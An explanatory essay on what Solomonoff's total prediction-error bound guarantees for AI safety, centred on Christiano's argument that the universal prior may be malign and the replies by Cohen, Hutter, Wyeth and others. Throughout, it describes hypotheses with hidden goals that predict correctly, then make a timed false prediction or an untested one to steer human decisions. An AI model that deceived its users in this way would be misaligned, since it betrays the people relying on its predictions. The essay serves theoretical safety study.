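# What Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error does and does not guarantee for AI safety

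## Solomonoff's error bound and what it leaves open

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of observations without knowing what process generates it. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964. The method starts with every hypothesis a computer could in principle run, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as data come in. No machine can carry it out exactly, because no program can compute the weights. Researchers use it as a benchmark for practical predictors and, in AI safety, as a simple model of a very powerful learner.

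Much of the appeal of Solomonoff induction rests on a theorem. If the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, the predictor's errors over an endless sequence add up to a finite total. Solomonoff gave the first version in 1978, as Marcus Hutter recounts in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2000). The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Their timing hardly matters for a weather forecaster, who makes many small errors that do roughly equal harm, but it matters a good deal if one wrong prediction can do harm that later accuracy cannot repair.

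### Hypotheses, weights and the mixture

At each step the predictor has seen some symbols, say a string of 0s and 1s, and gives a probability for the next one. A hypothesis is a program or probability distribution that predicts the whole sequence, such as "the binary digits of π" or "independent flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time". The true hypothesis is the distribution that generates the data.

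The description length of a hypothesis, K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. The universal prior gives each hypothesis the weight 2^-K, so every extra bit halves the weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this weight as the probability that fair coin flips produce a particular K-bit program for a universal computer. K depends on the programming language, though for any two reasonable languages the difference is at most a constant. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats the warning that a poor enough choice of language, or universal machine, makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

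The Bayesian mixture combines the hypotheses. Its probability for a string is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to that string:

P(x) = w₁·H₁(x) + w₂·H₂(x) + w₃·H₃(x) + …

The predicted probability of the next bit is P(x followed by that bit) divided by P(x). Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that updating the weights after each symbol gives the same answer. Each update multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. So as long as two hypotheses make identical predictions, the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value.

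### The total error bound

The usual penalty for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and 1/1024 gives a loss of ten bits. Suppose the true hypothesis is deterministic, so it gives probability 1 to the sequence that occurs, and let w be its prior weight. The proof of the bound then takes three lines.

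1. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × 1, so P(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w for every n.
2. P(x₁…xₙ) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave, step by step, to the symbols that occurred.
3. Taking minus log₂ turns the product into a sum, so the total log loss is log₂(1/P(x₁…xₙ)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

Under the universal prior, log₂(1/w) equals K. If the true hypothesis has a complexity of 100 bits, the predictor's total log loss over all time is therefore at most 100 bits. The predictor loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that the bound could hardly be improved for binary data, because each step reveals at most one bit about the environment.

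If the true hypothesis is random, even a perfect predictor has log loss, so error is better measured as the gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over possible symbols of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they share no possible symbols. The expected total of this distance over all steps is at most ln(1/w), which is about 69 for a 100-bit hypothesis. A much larger total is also unlikely, since the probability that it exceeds ln(1/w) by more than 10 is below 1%.

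Recent work keeps to this long-run standard. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses cumulative squared error as its main criterion. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study, calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns, but sets no limit on how long this may take.

### One false bit at step T

Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 2^-100 and a rival has weight 2^-90. The rival agrees with the true hypothesis on every bit until step T, when it predicts the opposite bit with certainty. If the data have contradicted every other hypothesis by then, the rival has 1024 times the weight of the true hypothesis, so the mixture gives the false bit a probability of 1024/1025, or 99.9%. When the true bit arrives, the log loss is log₂(1025), just over 10 bits. The rival's weight drops to zero because it gave the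 true bit zero probability, and the predictor never errs again.

The predictor stays within the bound even though it is almost certain of a falsehood at step T. If the prior weights of all hypotheses sum to one, its error before T totals just under 90 bits, accumulated while ruling out every hypothesis except these two. Step T adds the remaining 10 bits, bringing the total to exactly the 100 allowed.

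If we swap the weights, giving 2^-90 to the true hypothesis and 2^-100 to the rival, the false bit gets a probability of 1/1025, about 0.1%, and the loss at T is about a thousandth of a bit. The only change is in the prior odds, meaning the rival's prior weight divided by that of the true hypothesis. If the odds are r, the false bit gets probability r/(1 + r).

A malign hypothesis predicts well until a chosen moment, then predicts falsely to influence whoever relies on the prediction. Its false prediction, placed where it does the most damage, is a timed error. Suppose a group of malign hypotheses all predict the same false bit at T, and let r be their combined weight divided by the true hypothesis's weight. A long record of success doesn't protect against a timed error, because the malign hypotheses made the same correct predictions as the true one, so r stays at its prior value however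 long the record is.

The bound does not depend on T, the step at which the timed error comes, so the total error allowed is the same whether T is ten or ten billion. T does affect the odds, because a program that changes its behaviour at step T has to specify T. The most straightforward rival is a copy of the true hypothesis with an added instruction to flip the bit at T. This instruction adds about K(T) bits, where K(T) is the description length of the number T. For most numbers near a million, K(T) is 20 bits or more, which puts the odds at roughly one in a million or lower. Round numbers such as 2^20 have much shorter descriptions. A rival may also tie the switch to a recognisable event, in which case the program has to include a description of the event.

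A rival hypothesis that copies the true one and flips its predictions on a trigger therefore starts with a lower probability. To be more probable than the true hypothesis, a malign hypothesis needs a shorter description, including its trigger. In the example, its description was ten bits shorter. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such hypotheses may exist.

### What one catastrophe costs

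Someone who acts on predictions cares about the loss that follows from each action, which log loss in bits does not measure. Solomonoff's squared-error theorem did not settle how large that loss could be. Hutter noted in 2000 that the theorem alone allowed Solomonoff's predictor to make infinitely many errors even where a predictor that knew the true distribution would make finitely many. For example, the error probability at step n could shrink like 1/n for Solomonoff's predictor and like 1/n² for the informed one without violating the theorem.

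Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, closed that hole. The setting is general: at each step the system picks an action, the next symbol arrives, and the pair determines a loss between 0 and 1. The system always picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. Let L be its total expected loss, and L* that of an informed predictor who does the same with the true distribution. Then

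L − L* ≤ 2D + 2√(L*·D), where D ≤ ln(1/w).

If the informed predictor has zero loss, L is at most 2 ln(1/w). For a 100-bit true hypothesis, this bound is 2 × 100 × ln 2, or about 139.

The bound is measured in units of the largest possible single loss. Suppose a catastrophe is a single error whose harm cannot be undone or outweighed by later accuracy. The theorem can cover it only if we assign that harm a finite size and scale it to 1. Everyday mistakes might then count as a millionth each. A bound of 139 leaves ample room for one catastrophe. For the bound to fall below 1, the predictor would have to start out more than 60% confident in the true hypothesis, and nobody starts with that much confidence over a universal class of hypotheses.

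Minimising expected loss does make a system somewhat cautious. Rathmanner and Hutter give the case of a patient with a 10% chance of cancer. If missing a cancer is a hundred times worse than treating a healthy person, the right decision is to treat. Similarly, suppose that at step T the true hypothesis predicts that an action will be catastrophic and the rival predicts that it will be harmless. At odds of 1024 to 1 against the true hypothesis, the mixture still gives catastrophe a probability of 1/1025. The system therefore holds back if the loss from holding back is less than about a thousandth of the loss from the catastrophe, and otherwise goes ahead. At higher odds the threshold shrinks in proportion.

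### What the bound rules out, and its assumptions

Under the theorem, the predictor cannot keep making errors above a fixed size forever. The expected number of steps at which its probability for a symbol is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε², however long the sequence runs. For a 100-bit hypothesis and errors above ten percentage points, that is fewer than 7,000 steps on average. Hutter also shows that error bounds of this kind are tight, in the sense that no predictor can do better for some classes of hypotheses and some weights.

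A hypothesis also loses weight if it keeps making false predictions. Suppose a rival gives the true bit a probability of 1/4 at some steps where the true hypothesis gives it 1. Each such prediction divides the rival's odds against the true hypothesis by four, so odds that start at 1024 to 1 are even after five. The number of errors is still limited if the false predictions are spread over many rivals, each with its own T. Whenever the false bit gets half the probability or more, at least half of the remaining weight is lost. If the rivals together start at 1024 to 1, there can be at most ten such errors.

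All of this assumes that the hypotheses considered include the true one. If they include only a close approximation, whose total divergence from the true distribution is at most c, Hutter shows that the bound grows by only c. The guarantee is much weaker if only part of the data follows a computable pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences in which a program fixes some bits and the others are arbitrary. The predictor still learns the patterned bits in the limit, but the bound on its summed squared error is exponential in the length of the program, whereas the ordinary bound is linear. For a 100-bit program, an exponential bound is too large to be useful in practice.

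The loss theorem also assumes that the system's decisions do not influence the data. Hutter lists this among its few assumptions, along with the limit on the size of any single loss. The theorem therefore does not cover a predictor whose advice changes what happens next.

The sum includes only prediction errors on the sequence that occurs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about what would have followed a different history. Chernov and colleagues also point out that the universal predictor can do very badly after a history that is atypical of the true distribution, and that the total error stays small only because such histories are rare.

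### Bounds on the next prediction and on the future

Hutter writes that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". A separate guarantee is available for simple classes of hypotheses. If every hypothesis treats the observations as independent draws from one fixed distribution, like rolls of a die, the expected squared Hellinger distance at step n is at most K·ln 2/n, up to a constant factor, so late errors are small. But such a class contains no hypothesis that changes its behaviour at step T, so the problem of a late change cannot arise.

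For the universal class, Hutter could derive only what the 2007 paper calls weak instantaneous bounds. When the sequence is computable, the probability that the predictor gives to a wrong symbol at step n lies, up to constant factors, between

2^-K(n) and 2^(2K − K(n)),

where K is the description length of the sequence so far and K(n) that of the number n. The proof of the lower bound is the copy-and-flip construction again. For every program that reproduces the data, there is another that runs it for n − 1 symbols, prints a wrong one and halts, at an extra cost of K(n) bits. Some weight on a timed error is therefore always present, whatever the data.

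An odd side effect of this result is that, after a long run of 1s, the predictor gives a 0 more probability at step numbers that have a short description than at arbitrary ones. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a million observations with 982,093. A 0 is very unlikely after either, but more likely after a million.

The upper bound is the one that could help with safety, because it limits the combined weight of everything that goes wrong at step n, relative to the weight of what fits the data. But it only becomes informative very late. For a 100-bit sequence, it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until K(n) passes 200 bits. That requires n to be at least around 2^185, while fewer than 2^59 seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

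Bounds on future error do more. Chernov and colleagues ask how much error remains once the predictor has seen n symbols, and show that the expected sum is at most

(K(true hypothesis, given the data) + K(n)) · ln 2,

plus a constant. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the true hypothesis to someone who already has the data. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows over six million bits of error. After a single image the new one allows only a constant, as common sense would suggest.

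One of their lemmas shows that the K(n) term can be the full loss at a single step. For a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever, the true hypothesis is trivial to describe once l is known. The predictor has been right for a long time when the first 1 arrives, but its log loss at that step is still about K(l) bits. A refined version of the bound replaces K(n) with a term that stays small for typical data, but it measures the description of the true hypothesis more strictly, so the loss at the switch from zeros to ones is just as large.

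In the two-hypothesis example, we can treat the weights just before T as a new prior and repeat the three-line derivation. The true hypothesis now has weight 1/1025, so the remaining log loss is at most log₂(1025) bits. The data have cut the bound from 100 bits to about 10, but all 10 can still fall on the next prediction. To keep the probability of the false bit below 50%, the bound would have to be under one bit, which means the odds of the false hypothesis against the true one would have to be below one. Data on which the two hypotheses agree cannot lower those odds, so the prior must already put them below one.

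## Christiano's argument that the universal prior may be malign

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano imagined an AI that uses Solomonoff induction to predict a camera's output, a long string of bits. The AI's makers base economically important decisions on its predictions. Christiano argued that malign hypotheses would then hold much, and probably most, of the weight, because the true hypothesis has a long description in this case and intelligent beings in simpler universes might supply a shorter one. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter note in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that Christiano thinks it possible, rather than likely, that the argument applies to the advanced AI systems people will build.

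### What it takes to describe a camera feed

A program that prints the camera's bits by simulating our universe has two parts. The first gives the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and may be short. The second specifies where in that universe to read. It must identify the planet, the camera, the camera's path through space and how the camera turns light into bits. This part is long because fundamental physics doesn't single out this camera. In a later discussion, Christiano used 1,000 bits as an admittedly arbitrary figure for its length.

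He concluded that there was "room for improvement": some other program might print the same bits from a place that is easier to describe.

### Beings in simple universes

A universe can be far simpler than ours and still contain life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. Programmers have written it in as little as six bytes. Xu estimates that the program would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so the program can run until life has evolved and spread through most of its universe.

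Suppose these beings discover that their physics is simple. They can then infer that the universal prior gives their universe a fair amount of weight, and that some short programs print whatever happens at certain easily described places in it. They can work out which places those are and write bits there, which gives them some influence over the decisions of anyone in another universe who relies on the universal prior.

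To use this influence, the beings first have to match the data. They print what the other person's camera records, which keeps their weight while competing hypotheses drop out. When a decision that matters to them comes up, they deliberately print a wrong prediction. It might, for instance, lead the person to write and run a program that serves the beings' ends. They lose their weight as a result, but they had built it up for this purpose.

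Most civilisations might not adopt the plan, but this adds few bits to the description. If a civilisation adopts it with a probability of 1%, the addition is log₂ 100, or about 7 bits. Leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting, Christiano thought the combined starting weight of such beings could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. Xu's range for a universe with such beings in it starts at 10 bytes, or 80 bits. Christiano and Xu both find the argument convincing, but their estimates differ by at least 50 bits, a factor of about 10^15 in weight.

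### The anthropic update

The beings can't tell which camera they are supposed to imitate, so they pick a sequence at random from those they would like to influence. The more sequences they choose among, the smaller the chance that they pick ours, and each halving of that chance is equivalent to one more bit of program length.

The true hypothesis has to locate the camera among every place a program could read from, including the insides of stars. The beings choose only among the sequences they care about, which are those that someone feeds into the universal prior to make an important decision. Christiano calls this restriction the anthropic update. If one candidate sequence in a quadrillion is used this way, the beings need about 50 fewer bits (log₂ of a quadrillion) to specify a sequence.

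The choice of programming language also helps the beings, because they gain most from people whose language makes the beings' universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the true hypothesis takes 300 bits. If the beings chose blindly among all places, their hypothesis would need the same 300 bits to pick out our camera, plus 30 bits for their universe and 7 for their 1% plan. At 337 bits, its prior odds relative to the true hypothesis would be 2^-37, which is negligible. If the anthropic update saves 50 bits, the total falls to 287, which is 13 bits shorter than the true hypothesis and gives prior odds of 8192 to 1 in the beings' favor. Their hypothesis has the higher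 prior whenever the update saves more than the 37 bits needed to specify their universe and plan.

All of this is compatible with the total error bound. As in the earlier example with two hypotheses, the predictor uses up the loss the bound allows. It loses about 287 of the 300 bits before the timed error and the other 13 at it. Christiano's argument therefore depends on prior odds above one, not on a flaw in the theorem.

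He also supported the argument with log loss. The beings are trying to print the distribution of all the sequences that people feed into important uses of the universal prior. No predictor has a lower average log loss over those uses than this distribution, so the beings' share of the weight should grow, on average, as data come in. On one particular camera, however, the true hypothesis still predicts better, and the beings can stay ahead only if their head start is large enough.

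### Does deception cost extra bits?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic AI as a safer design, cites Christiano's post and replies that hidden goals lengthen a hypothesis. Ten extra bits of instructions cut its prior weight by a factor of 1024, and elaborate scheming would need many more. Adding goals to a model of the world would also tend to make its predictions worse, which would reduce a scheming hypothesis's weight further.

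The objection is correct for a copy of the true hypothesis with a flip added at step T, but Xu had already answered it for the beings. Their program contains only physics, a starting state and a rule for reading out bits. The beings think of the deception themselves as the program runs, so nobody has to write it in, and the universal prior does not penalize the time their thinking takes. The objection is stronger in its own setting, a learned network of simple causes and effects, where no short hypothesis is likely to simulate a whole universe.

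### Can the beings know how their universe is read?

Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, raised a different difficulty in 2021. Each program can be treated as a Turing machine, a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The beings live on its work tapes, while the predictions go onto a separate output tape that has no effect on their world. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, an equally likely machine writes a 0 instead. So the beings cannot learn which of their actions would print which bit, however clever they are. Cohen saw no reason why the machine should read from a spot that looks special to them.

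Christiano answered with a story told from inside such a universe, where a civilisation finds that its physics amounts to a Turing machine with 22 states. It has simulated vast numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. It devotes a tiny fraction of its resources, still a billion billion years of effort, to studying how a program might read bits out of its world. It then writes its message wherever such a program might read, in physics experiments of unprecedented energy, star-sized clumps of matter and a quadrillion cameras, but never finds out whether any of this worked.

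Nearly all of these guesses would be wrong, but a random readout rule is also unlikely to pick out the camera on Earth. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2^-1000 of all readout rules print what our camera records, while a fraction 2^-600 read the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The symmetry between 0 and 1 adds one bit to both sides, so it does not affect the comparison.

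I think that is a fair answer to Cohen's objection as first stated.

The beings don't need to know how programs read their universe, because the argument depends only on the total weight of the programs that do read their message. But the figures of 600 and 1,000 bits are invented, and Christiano granted one point against the argument, which is that our camera is somewhat easier to find because it exists early in history, in a world with less going on.

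Cohen also doubted the beings' motive, arguing that reasonable beings wouldn't commit resources to a plan that is unlikely to work and gives them no feedback. Acting with a probability of only 1% would use fewer resources but also reduce the benefit. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. At odds of 1000 to 1 the beings control 99.9% of the prediction, and if they halve their weight they still control 99.8%. This reply works only if the beings already have far more weight than the competing hypotheses. Christiano also conceded that the plan depends on how such beings make decisions. If none of them see a reason to influence someone who merely reasons about them, the argument fails.

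### Sampling important worlds directly

Cohen made another point in 2021 that became the main objection in his 2025 paper with Hutter. A program without any beings could sample directly from whatever distribution of important worlds the beings sample from. Cohen and Hutter consider this program much simpler than one that contains the beings. It gets the full benefit of the anthropic update and never makes a timed error, so its weight supports correct predictions.

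In the 300-bit example, the direct program needs 250 bits to pick out our camera among the important sequences, plus the bits to define "important", which Cohen estimated at 30. Its total is then 280 bits, against the beings' 287. The odds change from 8192 to 1 in the beings' favour to 128 to 1 against them, so the false bit gets a probability below 1%.

Cohen's own estimates for the beings were much less favourable than the 37 bits used here:

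| What has to be specified | Cohen's estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| The program prints nothing before they act | 18 |
| They guess correctly how the output works | 40 |
| They decide to broadcast sequences used for important decisions | 15 |
| They decide to make a timed error | 5 |
| **Total for the beings** | **96** |
| **Direct sampling of important sequences** | **30** |

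A gap of 66 bits would settle the question, but Cohen was very unsure of the inputs, which ranged from 18 to 100 bits for direct sampling and from 18 to 150 bits for guessing the output. Christiano thought a program could also search many universes for patterns that look like deliberate messages, and that "message" is easier to define than "important decision". Cohen then lowered the 40 bits to 25 and tentatively put the two kinds of search within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

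Christiano doubts the direct program mainly because it has to define the universal prior. It needs that definition because "important" here means important to someone who uses that prior. Writing an interpreter for a programming language in that same language usually takes more bits than describing the simplest universes. The beings can work out the definition themselves, which takes time but no extra bits. Cohen expected them to face a similar overhead, because a universe that produces such thinkers has to be good at producing computation in general. Neither Christiano nor Cohen derived a figure.

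Cohen and Hutter also call it a mistake to start from the number of bits needed to locate the camera, since the beings have to identify the same location. They are right that this number can't favour the beings by itself. In the example, the 250 bits for choosing our camera among important sequences appear on both sides of the comparison, and the beings' advantage comes entirely from the 50 bits that the anthropic update saves.

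Finally, they argue that if the beings were the simplest explanation of a camera's data, we should believe the same about our own experience. The computer scientist Cole Wyeth used to find this kind of reasoning decisive.

### Wyeth's obstacles and Wei Dai's equal lengths

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, attributes the change to a difference between us and Solomonoff induction. We assume that whoever is making predictions is a thinking thing somewhere in the world. Without that assumption in Solomonoff's prior, the data could as easily come from a dust cloud, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. A hypothesis about beings who care only about decision-makers already implies most of that information, so it needs fewer extra bits. Wyeth now accepts that the argument "isn't obviously logically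 flawed".

Wei Dai, in a comment Wyeth quotes, argues that the two sides may have nearly equal description lengths. Suppose a universe called Adversaria has the same laws of physics as ours but a different starting state. Its inhabitants build a trillion physical replicas of our world, with hidden machinery for intervening at crucial events. The true hypothesis consists of the laws, our starting state and a pointer to our planet. The hypothesis for a replica has the same laws, but with Adversaria's starting state and a pointer to the replica. The replicas and their machinery arise through ordinary physics, so they add nothing to the description. If each replica has about the same weight as the original, together they far outweigh it.

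Much depends on how many bits it takes to point to a replica. If nothing else distinguishes the replicas, picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, and a trillion weights of 2^-40 add up to about one. The number of copies therefore raises the odds only if pointing to one replica takes about the same number of bits as pointing to the original planet, as Wei Dai assumes. He also assumes that civilisations at our stage fairly often go on to create such replicas.

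Wyeth lists further conditions. Adversaria has to be simple, and life probably has to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Our universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor has to be able to reason about Adversaria. Each condition that only some universes meet lowers the prior weight of the malign hypotheses.

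Specifying when to intervene also takes bits. Wyeth argues that pivotal moments have short descriptions, but that only a limited number of moments can. Fewer than 2^20 moments, about a million, can have descriptions under 20 bits, which is at most about one in a thousand of the billion seconds in 32 years. As such moments pass without an intervention, the hypotheses that predicted one lose weight. Wyeth doesn't regard this as a refutation of Christiano's argument, because description lengths grow very slowly with time and the threat could distort predictions for many years, particularly around important moments.

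### Nobody can compute the universal prior

In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether the beings could carry out their plan. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings who live inside a program can neither compute it nor simulate anyone who does. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the prior's would-be users can't compute it either.

The beings can only simulate people who use some practical approximation. But a practical method has to favour programs that run fast, and a program that simulates a whole universe before printing its first useful bit is extremely slow. So, nostalgebraist argued, the beings can't reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and they can't influence the practical methods that they can reason about.

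One reply was that rough knowledge is enough. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh the panel's advice, and tailor their own advice accordingly, without simulating the government or the other nine experts. According to nostalgebraist, this reply assumes that small approximation errors have only small effects, but a small error may change the outcome completely when a system contains a model of itself.

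The objection mainly weakens the motive for influencing the universal prior. The prior's weights don't depend on whether anyone uses it, but beings who expect no one to use it have little reason to try. If only one civilisation in a million tries, that puts the malign hypotheses at a disadvantage of about 20 bits. Christiano had in mind an AI that reasons abstractly about the universal prior and acts on its conclusions, which it can do without computing the prior. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) leaves open whether the argument applies to systems that only approximate Solomonoff induction, because the argument relies on an uncomputable limit and approximations that run in a reasonable time "could still be completely fine".

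## Whether the error bound makes Solomonoff induction a safe ideal

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the universal prior matters partly because it provides an idealised form of induction. This ideal is precise enough to prove theorems about, and it assumes only that some program could generate the data. It also has unlimited computing power, so any faults that remain cannot be explained by a lack of computation. Cohen observed in 2021 that if neural networks had hidden goals but perfect Bayesian learners did not, greater intelligence would seem to remove the problem.

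We can drop even the assumption about the data if we compare the predictor with its own hypotheses instead of with the truth. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives the proof in *Solomonoff induction*.

### Bounds for predictors that can run

The best argument for relying on the bound comes from versions that cover computable learners. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers a learner that sees an input, predicts a yes-or-no label, and then sees the true label. Its hypotheses are all bit strings of one fixed length, run as programs with a cap on time and memory. Every string starts with the same weight, but simple programs still get more weight in total. If 100 bits are enough to specify a program, the remaining bits can be anything, so a fraction 2^-100 of all the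 strings behaves the same way.

For every program p that stays within the caps, the expected totals then satisfy

learner's log loss ≤ p's log loss + length of p in bits.

Bushnaq's bound requires the labels to come from some probabilistic program, but the inputs can come from anywhere. Much of learning theory assumes that all data are independent draws from one distribution, so training on photographs of animals outdoors gives no guarantee for photographs taken indoors. Bushnaq's bound covers both kinds of photograph. According to a footnote in *From SLT to AIT*, probably nothing in this part is new, though many people who know the field did not know it.

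The caps on time and memory do weaken the guarantee. The true hypothesis may be too slow to qualify, and then the guarantee only compares the learner with the best program within the caps, which may keep making errors forever. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long and loses 0.01 bits more per prediction than the true hypothesis would. After a million predictions, the guarantee allows the learner to be 11,000 bits behind the true hypothesis, and this allowance keeps growing, so the total error no longer has a finite bound. Bushnaq notes that fast, accurate programs do seem to exist for many real problems, but does not know why.

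The second result concerns Bayesian learning on neural networks. The learner considers every setting of a network's parameters within a large box, gives them all equal weight at first, and averages their predictions. Pick any one setting. Let V be the fraction of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of that setting's, on every possible input. Over N predictions,

learner's log loss ≤ chosen setting's log loss + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

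With V = 2^-5000, ε = 0.001 and a million predictions, the learner does at most 6,000 bits worse than the chosen setting, with 5,000 bits coming from V and 1,000 from ε. A smaller ε reduces the second part but also shrinks V, which increases the first. The bound holds when conditions change because it requires agreement on every possible input. Singular learning theory, which Bushnaq builds on, requires only a close fit on average over the training distribution.

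It is still an open question how closely a network's prior resembles a prior over programs. Bushnaq's definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and a polynomial can't imitate a general computer. Bushnaq had hoped to prove that the two priors match closely for transformers (the networks behind today's language models) when they write out intermediate steps, but the proof was harder than expected.

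Neither bound prevents a burst of errors when conditions change. Suppose a 3,000-bit program correctly classifies only outdoor photographs, and a 5,000-bit program correctly classifies both outdoor and indoor ones. After a million outdoor photographs, the shorter program still has 2^2000 times the weight of the longer one. When the first indoor photographs arrive, the learner follows the shorter program and may lose up to about 2,000 bits before it recovers. The arithmetic is the same as for a timed error, although neither program here is malign.

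### The 2025 exchange about hidden goals

Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argued over these bounds. One preferred to reason about induction that limits the length and running time of programs, and thought that it behaved sanely. The other objected that these limits exclude our own universe, which is extremely slow to compute, so the remaining programs are not meant as descriptions of reality, and asked how we know that they generalise well, don't make predictions that influence the outcome, and have no goals of their own. "Because we have the prediction error bounds," the first replied. The second thought the bounds were useless for establishing this, since a program with goals could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bounds ruled such programs out.

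The claim about generalisation follows from the theorem if the claim is about total error. Over many decisions with similar stakes, the capped learner will do almost as well as the best fast program, even if the inputs change. The theorem doesn't support the claim about goals, because it deals only with the probabilities that programs give to observed data. It doesn't distinguish between two programs that give the same probabilities, however they work internally. Like Hutter's loss theorem, it also doesn't cover predictions that influence the outcome.

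The second commenter is also right about timing. At odds of 1024 to 1, a timed error adds ten bits to the total error, an average of only 0.00001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. The bound therefore allows such an error, but it doesn't show that a malign hypothesis has enough weight to cause one. Showing that takes a separate argument about prior odds, such as Christiano's.

Part of the dispute was whether the capped search would settle on a program that is itself a learner. The second commenter suspected it would settle on a compact one, possibly with goals, because a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than many kinds of learner. The first thought a learning program that runs another program is almost never the shortest way to write the second one. A learning program also loses weight while it learns the details of the world from the data, since each bit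 of log loss halves its weight. If an exact description of the world takes 5,000 bits and the learning program 500, the learning program keeps the greater weight only if it loses fewer than 4,500 bits while it learns. The second commenter also feared that such a program would stay in place if the search found it first. That can happen in a search that keeps one candidate at a time, but a Bayesian mixture contains every hypothesis from the start.

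The second commenter's best point was that a program could make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. Suppose a system chooses between two medicines by predicting what each would do. A malign hypothesis falsely predicts that the better one would kill the patient, so the system prescribes the other, whose effect the hypothesis predicts correctly. The false prediction is never tested, so it adds nothing to the total error and the hypothesis loses no weight. The hypothesis can do the same with the next patient, whereas a timed error would use up its weight.

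Prior odds below one also give less protection here. A hypothesis with odds of one in a thousand can still determine the choice if the harm it predicts is more than about a thousand times the benefit at stake.

The first commenter also conceded that the proof assumes programs only output predictions, while a program on a physical computer might interfere with the hardware.

### Correct reasoning or an attack

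Wyeth used to defend the universal prior on different grounds, arguing that if it is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives serious weight to the possibility that simulators will interfere with the data, then we should take that possibility seriously too. On this view, that weight reflects something true about the predictor's situation rather than an attack on the predictor.

The reply rests on the difference that changed Wyeth's mind, which is that Solomonoff induction's prior, unlike ours, doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. This is why only the beings get the 50-bit saving in the 300-bit example. But anyone who uses a predictor for an important decision already knows that the data go to a predictor. If the prior included this fact, the true hypothesis would need only 250 bits, and the odds in the beings' favour would fall from 8192 to 1 to about one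 in 137 billion. The predictor here assigns a high probability to the simulators only because its prior leaves out something its user knows.

The older view is still right about cases in which the odds stay high after this correction. Wei Dai's physical replicas of our world are such a case if pointing to a replica takes as few bits as pointing to the original. A careful human reasoner who accepted those premises would have to take the replicas seriously too. The total error bound doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of case, since it holds for any prior that gives the true hypothesis some weight.

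Wyeth compares the predictor to someone who finds it surprising that they are a thinking being and not a rock, concludes that a thinking being who cares about them probably made the world, and decides they had better do what it wants. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a mind that considers itself separate from the physical world, but carries very little weight for one that expects to be part of it.

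Other commenters asked whether a better decision rule would solve the problem. An agent might resolve never to do what simulators want, which would remove their reason to simulate it. The objection was that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision rule, and to the agent a malign hypothesis is just one of those beliefs. The resolution could work against simulators who make recognisable threats or offers, but not against a false prediction that a medicine is lethal.

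Wyeth's own guess is that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and that the question may turn out to be purely academic.

### From the ideal to trained systems

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argued the opposite in 2016. Any realistic AI has to model a world far more complex than itself, so it must reason about that world abstractly instead of simulating it. If it has good reason to think that a superintelligence elsewhere wants to simulate it, it will conclude that it is probably in a simulation, whether or not it uses the universal prior.

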